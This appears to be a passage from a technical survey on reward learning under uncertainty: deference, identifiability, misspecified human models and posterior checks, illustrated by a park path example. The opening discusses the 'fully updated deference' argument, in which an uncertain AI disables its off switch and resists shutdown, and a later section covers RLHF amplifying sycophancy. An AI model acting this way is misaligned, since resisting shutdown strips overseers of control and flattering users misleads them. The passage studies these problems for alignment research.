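Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this is a basic obstacle to making an AI accept shutdown by leaving it uncertain about its objective. An uncertain AI may defer to people because they know something it doesn't, but it may do better by avoiding shutdown, learning everything it can about its objective by observing people, and then pursuing what it has inferred. In the lava example, waiting for approval from a person with β = 1 is worth 2.87, while learning the lava's value from the person's behaviour and then acting alone is worth 3. The robot would therefore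 rather disable its off switch and learn, if doing so reduces its reward by less than 0.13. A sufficiently capable AI could foresee that it will stop deferring later, so it might resist shutdown from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their game, where the person's decision is the robot's only source of information.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this argument as a response from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organization, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which favours building AI that is uncertain about human preferences. It illustrates the worry with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and willing to learn it from people, but no answer they give can make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

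If the posterior concentrates on the true reward, the loss of deference does little harm, because the robot will do what the person wants. The objection matters when the prior excludes the true reward or the likelihood models people's behaviour wrongly. *Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment* disputes how much weight the objection deserves, but allows that the approach may have other problems that nobody can solve. In a comment on that post, Paul Christiano says the disagreement is about what people hope to gain from uncertainty. A designer still needs a learning procedure that reaches the right answer given unlimited data. Many researchers doubt that they can write one, so they want an AI that accepts correction even after it has learned the wrong values, and uncertainty alone doesn't provide this.

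Milli and colleagues simulated one such failure by removing features from the robot's model. The robot became less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still eventually learned to act well, so the researchers recommend including too many features rather than too few.

They also found a way for the robot to detect missing features, using the maximum-likelihood weights instead of the posterior mean. Maximum-likelihood weights fitted to a single order almost always make that order look best, unless no possible weights could. During the first ten rounds, the robot obeys every order and checks how often the weights fitted to that order alone would have led it to choose the same action. If the share is clearly below 1, people are giving orders that the robot's features can't explain,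 and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them in the long run when none were.

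## Testing whether the posterior can be trusted

A posterior over reward functions can mislead a robot for three reasons: the person's choices may not determine the reward, the model of how people choose may be wrong, or the computed posterior may poorly approximate the correct one. The table gives an example of each from the park.

| Problem | Example | Effect of more answers of the same kind | How to detect it |
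| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices don't determine the reward | No path crosses a flower bed | The posterior for flowers stays as wide as the prior | Change the prior and see whether the posterior changes just as much |
| Wrong model | Path B passes a school, and the robot has no feature for schools | The posterior narrows onto a wrong value | Ask a different kind of question |
| Poor approximation | The Laplace approximation gives high values of w too little probability | The error often shrinks, but a sampler can stay stuck | Compare with a more exact method, or test on simulated people |

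A wide posterior is appropriate when the evidence is weak, and a robot can respond to it by acting cautiously or asking more questions. A narrow posterior around the wrong value is more dangerous because it gives the robot no reason to do either.

### What choices can determine

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which reward functions would remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. When the data are comparisons, this depends on how people make mistakes.

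Suppose a person's choices follow the Boltzmann likelihood with a known β. If they answer the same question often enough, the learner knows the probability of each answer and can solve for the difference in reward:

R(A) − R(B) = ln(P(A) / P(B)) / β

The learner can therefore infer the size of the difference from how often the person makes mistakes. At β = 1, a person with w = 1.5 picks path A 73% of the time, and one with w = 4 picks it 99.8% of the time. If neither made mistakes, both would always pick A, and the learner would know only that w is at least 1.

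Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann comparisons between clips of any length determine the reward for every possible step. These include comparisons between a single step and an empty clip, which show whether the step's reward is positive or negative. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't show this. If people compare only complete trajectories from the start, the learner still can't detect the "height" bonus described earlier.

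If a person makes no mistakes, each choice shows only which trajectory is better. This can be enough if the robot asks about many trade-offs, such as whether the person would walk two or three extra steps to spare one cell of grass, but it may not be when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a person prefers the kiosk to a café and the café to a bench. The robot can go to the café, or follow a path that leads to the kiosk or the bench with equal probability. If the three places are worth 10, 9 and 0, the café is the better choice. If they are worth 10, 1 and 0, the gamble is better, although the order is the same. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between gambles determine the sizes of reward differences, up to an overall scale, even if the person makes no mistakes.

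The sizes the robot infers from ordinary comparisons therefore depend on the noise model. Suppose a person has w = 4 and β = 1 but answers one question in five at random because they aren't paying attention. They pick path A 89.8% of the time, and a learner that assumes Boltzmann noise concludes that w = 2.09. The learner correctly infers that the person prefers A, but it would cross a cell of grass to save three steps, while the person would take the extra steps to avoid the grass. Asking the person about that trade-off directly would reveal the error.

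Demonstrations leave a different ambiguity. Suppose a step leads to pavement with probability 0.9 and slips onto grass with probability 0.1. A reward of −1 for the pavement and −11 for the grass gives an average of −2, and so does a reward of −2 for both. The expert behaves identically under either reward, so demonstrations cannot distinguish them. If the path becomes icy and both probabilities change to 0.5, the averages become −6 and −2. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the reward can depend on where a step ends, such differences can be arbitrarily large for any step whose transition probabilities change. Comparisons between clips avoid the problem for outcomes that the clips show, because the person can see whether the robot slipped. Combining sources of evidence therefore helps when they leave different things undetermined.

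### Why a posterior can narrow onto the wrong reward

Let q(c) be the actual probability that the person makes choice c. After n independent choices, the logarithm of the odds of w against w′ has changed on average by

n × Σ q(c) (log P(c | w) − log P(c | w′)) = n × (KL(q, P_w′) − KL(q, P_w))

Here P_w is the distribution of choices that the model predicts for w. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q log(q/P), which measures how poorly P predicts choices that follow q. It is zero only when the two distributions match. Since the odds change exponentially with n, nearly all the posterior probability ends up on the candidate with the smallest divergence, even if every candidate is wrong.

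Suppose the person doesn't mind grass (w = 0), but path B passes a school, and they would walk 4 extra steps to avoid disturbing it. The robot has no feature for schools. Path A is worth −6 to this person and path B is worth −4 − 4 = −8, so at β = 1 they pick A 88% of the time, the same rate as someone with w = 2 who doesn't care about schools.

After 44 choices of A and 6 of B, the odds of w = 2 against w = 1 are about 12 million to 1. If the designer holds out some answers to this question for testing, the average negative log probability of the robot's predictions is 0.37, the lowest any model could achieve.

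The robot then moves to a park with the same two paths but no school. It predicts that the person will choose A, but they choose B 88% of the time. The average negative log probability rises to 1.89, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Held-out answers from the first park could not have exposed this error, however many there were, because the wrong explanation predicts them as well as the right one does.

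If the designer adds a feature for the school, with a penalty s of either 0 or 4, answers about the first park depend only on 2w + s. With equal prior probabilities, the same 50 answers give a probability of about 0.5 each to w = 2 with no school penalty and w = 0 with a penalty of 4. The robot would then correctly treat the choice in the second park as uncertain. Leaving out the feature had made the robot certain of w, although the answers did not determine it.

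Collecting answers from both parks doesn't fix the model that lacks the school feature. If the person chooses B in 44 of 50 answers from the second park, the combined data contain 50 choices of each path. The robot becomes almost certain that w = 1 and wrongly predicts an even split in each park.

A model can fail even when each option has its own reward and no features are involved. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an example with four answers to a user who holds a false belief. Answers a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the belief. People usually prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b, so no set of rewards can reproduce their choices. Across comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited data gives the agreeing answers an average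 reward 0.066 lower than that of the correcting ones.

With the same weighting, people choose the agreeing answer in only 48% of these pairs, so whether the fitted reward is wrong here depends on how we summarize inconsistent preferences. Shapira and colleagues also prove that the fitted reward will favour agreement if the average log-odds exceed ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the model's average error in predicting these choices and all actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.56. The result therefore holds for an imperfect model if its errors are small compared with the preference we want to measure.

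### Can the learner infer how people choose?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner can't infer both a person's reward and their way of choosing from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

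In the park, someone who picks path A 88% of the time could have w = 2 and β = 1. They could also have w = 0 and β = −1, meaning they don't mind grass but tend to pick the worse path. Observing them in more environments doesn't solve the general problem, because maximizing a reward and minimizing its negative produce the same behavior in every environment.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The program has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. If the planner ignores the reward, the program can be almost that short, while a realistic account of the person's preferences and biases would probably be longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the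 program's length, so the opposite reward is about as simple as the true one. These arguments are only partly formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they plan that can't be learned from observation. We already made one in the park example by fixing the weight on steps at −1, so a person who usually picks the shorter of two paved paths must have a positive β. This assumption seems safe, and it rules out the reversed explanation. Other cases are harder to judge. If someone always avoids the school, their choices don't show whether they care about the children or wrongly believe the path is closed.

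### How large an error can a small mistake cause?

No model of people is perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model gives only a slightly wrong reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give one discouraging and one encouraging answer for demonstrations. They study the single best-fitting reward, not a full posterior.

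When actions are continuous, it is possible to construct, for any set of demonstrations and any limit on the model's error, however small, a person whose behaviour stays within that limit but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. In one example, the reward depends on a single number between 0 and 1. When this number is below 0.001, the person is about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action from a tiny interval. If the interval is narrow enough, they still rarely choose from it, so their overall behaviour barely differs from the model's predictions. But if the only recorded action lies in the interval, it is strong evidence that the number is below 0.001, and the learner misses this evidence. The construction places the bias exactly where the data are, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

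The encouraging result assumes that the log-likelihood of every action curves downwards by at least some amount c in every direction as the weights change. Then

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × the model's average KL error

The model's error in this formula is its error at the true weights. In the school example, the person picks A with probability 0.881 at the true weight, w = 0, but the model predicts 0.119, which gives a KL error of 1.52. Between w = 0 and w = 2, c is 0.42, so the bound on the squared error in w is 7.3. The actual squared error is 4. The designer can't detect the problem from held-out answers, because they measure the model's error at the fitted weight, w = 2, where it is zero.

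The curvature assumption is also restrictive if we extend it to comparisons. With several weights, a single comparison gives no information in directions where the two trajectories don't differ, so c is zero. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails.

Their experiments support the encouraging result for some natural biases. In simulated grids and a spacecraft-landing game, they varied how much the demonstrator undervalued the future, how badly it misunderstood the environment, or how much it still had to learn. Smaller errors in the learner's model of the demonstrator led to smaller errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded 10 people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The inferred reward improved steadily as they gradually moved the learner's model from near-optimal play towards the imitation. However, the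 unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and the last model in the sequence imitated the same behaviour that the learner was trying to explain. Most designers can't improve their model of people so directly.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that knows a person's policy exactly and ask which errors in its model of the person still allow correct conclusions. If the person takes every action at least sometimes, and the best actions most often, the Boltzmann model still finds a reward with the right optimal policies. The reward is sure to rank all policies correctly only if the model's sole error is the value of β. If the model assumes that people never make mistakes, any error in it can lead to wrong conclusions.

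These guarantees require a learner that can adjust the reward freely, so that a wrong β only rescales the whole reward. In the park, the weight on steps is fixed, so the learner can't rescale the whole reward, and a wrong β changes how it trades grass against steps. A learner with a separate reward for every step could also assign the penalty to the cells near the school instead of to grass.

A wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can cause larger errors. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that no standard model can guarantee even a roughly correct reward if either is wrong by any amount. Suppose a person discounts the future by 0.9 per step, but the learner assumes 0.91. Adding 0.9h(s′) − h(s) to the reward for each step doesn't change the person's behaviour, whatever the heights h. But at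 a discount factor of 0.91, this bonus is equivalent to a penalty of 0.01h(s′) for entering cell s′. If a cell has a height of 1,000, the penalty for entering it is 10, even though the discount factors differ by only 0.01.

The example needs an enormous height, so a prior that favours modest rewards would make it improbable. A linear reward based on steps and grass rules it out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid these results, but the restricted set still has to contain the true reward.

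Skalse and Abate also disagree with Hong and colleagues about how to measure errors. Hong and colleagues use the distance between two sets of weights, which can be tiny even if the two rank all policies in opposite orders, because both may be close to zero. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that ignores overall scale and is zero only when two rewards rank all policies the same way. Under this measure, no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward can guarantee a small error, even if the person's behaviour differs only slightly from the prediction, because someone who is almost indifferent between all policies behaves almost like someone with the opposite preferences. If β is known, such a person has little at stake, so this result is less worrying than it sounds. The sensitivity to discounting and transitions is more serious, because it can affect people with strong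 preferences.

### When mistakes help

People's mistakes can make inference easier if the learner models them correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known rewards and biases, such as focusing on the near future or expecting good luck. In 20 random environments with 10 states each, 30 observed actions revealed more about the reward when the simulated person had a bias of the right strength than when they were perfectly rational. This held for every kind of bias except a model of how people perceive gains and losses.

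Biased behaviour is more informative than rational behaviour when it varies more with the reward. In one grid, a rational person always walked around a hole to reach the larger of two prizes. A short-sighted person took the smaller, nearer prize if it was worth anything, so their route showed whether that prize had any value. In a driving task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned 7 steps ahead behaved similarly under all of them. The learner's average negative log probability for the true reward was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 from guessing. For a driver who planned only 3 steps ahead, it was 0.690.

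The benefit disappears if the learner mistakes a bias for random noise. A short-sighted person who takes the nearer prize may not have considered the farther one, but a Boltzmann learner infers that the nearer prize is almost as valuable as the farther one. Chan and colleagues found that this error could make the posterior worse than the prior. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than the Boltzmann learner. All the people were simulated, so the results don't show which biases a designer should expect in real people.

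People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that sees a person's actions but not the rewards the person receives. What the observer can infer depends on how the person improves.

If the person's average loss per choice shrinks to zero, the learner can identify good behaviour by copying the person's most recent action. But it generally can't determine how much better one action is than another, because someone who eventually stops making mistakes no longer reveals the size of the difference. If the person's estimates of the rewards instead become accurate but their choices remain Boltzmann-noisy, the learner can recover these differences from how often the person chooses each action, provided it knows β and the sum of the rewards.

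Suppose a newcomer to the park has w = 2 and β = 1 but chooses at random the first 20 times. After 100 choices, they have picked path A about 80% of the time, and a learner that doesn't account for the early random choices estimates w as 1.71. After 400 choices, the estimate is 1.92. More data reduces this error because the person's behaviour approaches the assumed model, which doesn't happen when a feature is missing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove their results mathematically and don't test them on people.

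### A test procedure

The first test is the coverage check described earlier, which uses simulated people who choose exactly as the likelihood assumes. Chan and colleagues explain that simulation is necessary because nobody can observe a real person's reward function, and asking people to report it requires another assumption about how their answers relate to what they want. With 200 simulated people, about 180 of the 90% intervals should contain the true weight, and a count from about 172 to 188 is consistent with chance. QVIRL did well on this test and AVRIL did badly.

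The designer should also check the width of the intervals, because a program that ignored every answer and returned the prior would pass the coverage test. If a reliable method gives an interval for some weight that is as wide as the prior's, the questions don't provide information about that weight, and the designer needs different questions.

Next, the designer can simulate people who don't choose as the likelihood assumes, while the robot keeps its usual assumptions. For example, the simulated people might care about a school, plan only a few steps ahead, answer one question in five at random or still be learning. In the school example, the posterior for w is almost certain to exclude the true value after 50 answers, so the coverage is close to zero. The designer can use this test to find out which errors would be harmful, but not which ones real people make.

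The designer should fit the model to real people's choices in some environments and test it on their choices in others, where features that used to occur together no longer do. In the park without the school, the robot predicts a probability of 0.119 that the person will choose B. Three choices of B in a row would have a probability of only 0.0017, so a few answers can expose an error that thousands of answers from the old park could not. The designer can also fit w separately in each park. Estimates of 2 in one and 0 in the other show that the model is missing something.

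One useful test is to have the person choose between two trajectories with identical features. Suppose two paths both take 4 steps and cross 2 cells of grass, but only one passes the school. Every value of w and β predicts that the person will choose each path half the time. The person in our example avoids the school 98% of the time, so the robot can tell that it lacks a feature, but not which one. The designer doesn't have to think of schools in advance. Comparing paths with matching features through different parts of the park is enough, as long as some of them differ in something the person cares about.

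The designer should then refit the posterior under other assumptions and see whether the robot's decisions change. In the school example, β = 0.5 gives an estimate of w = 3, and β = 2 gives w = 1.5. The robot takes path A in every case, so varying β alone would make its decision look reliable. But adding a feature for the school splits the posterior between w = 0 and w = 2, and the two paths then have the same expected reward in the park without the school. Stable decisions are therefore reassuring only if the designer has varied the assumptions that matter, such as which features the model includes.

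Finally, the robot can look for input that none of its hypotheses explains, a problem called hypothesis space misspecification. For each group of answers, it finds the w and β that fit best. If that β is close to zero, even the best-fitting reward predicts the answers little better than chance. The robot should then learn little from them and ask for help. Milli and colleagues used a similar check for a robot that receives orders.

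A low β can also mean that the person is careless or finds the two paths equally good. Repeating the question helps distinguish these cases from a missing feature. A careless or indifferent person will give mixed answers, but someone who dislikes walking past the school will keep choosing the other path. The check misses errors whose effects the existing features can reproduce, so it would not flag the original answers about A and B, which w = 2 explains perfectly. When a check finds unexplained answers, the designer can ask the person why, which may reveal a feature to add or a mistaken belief to correct.
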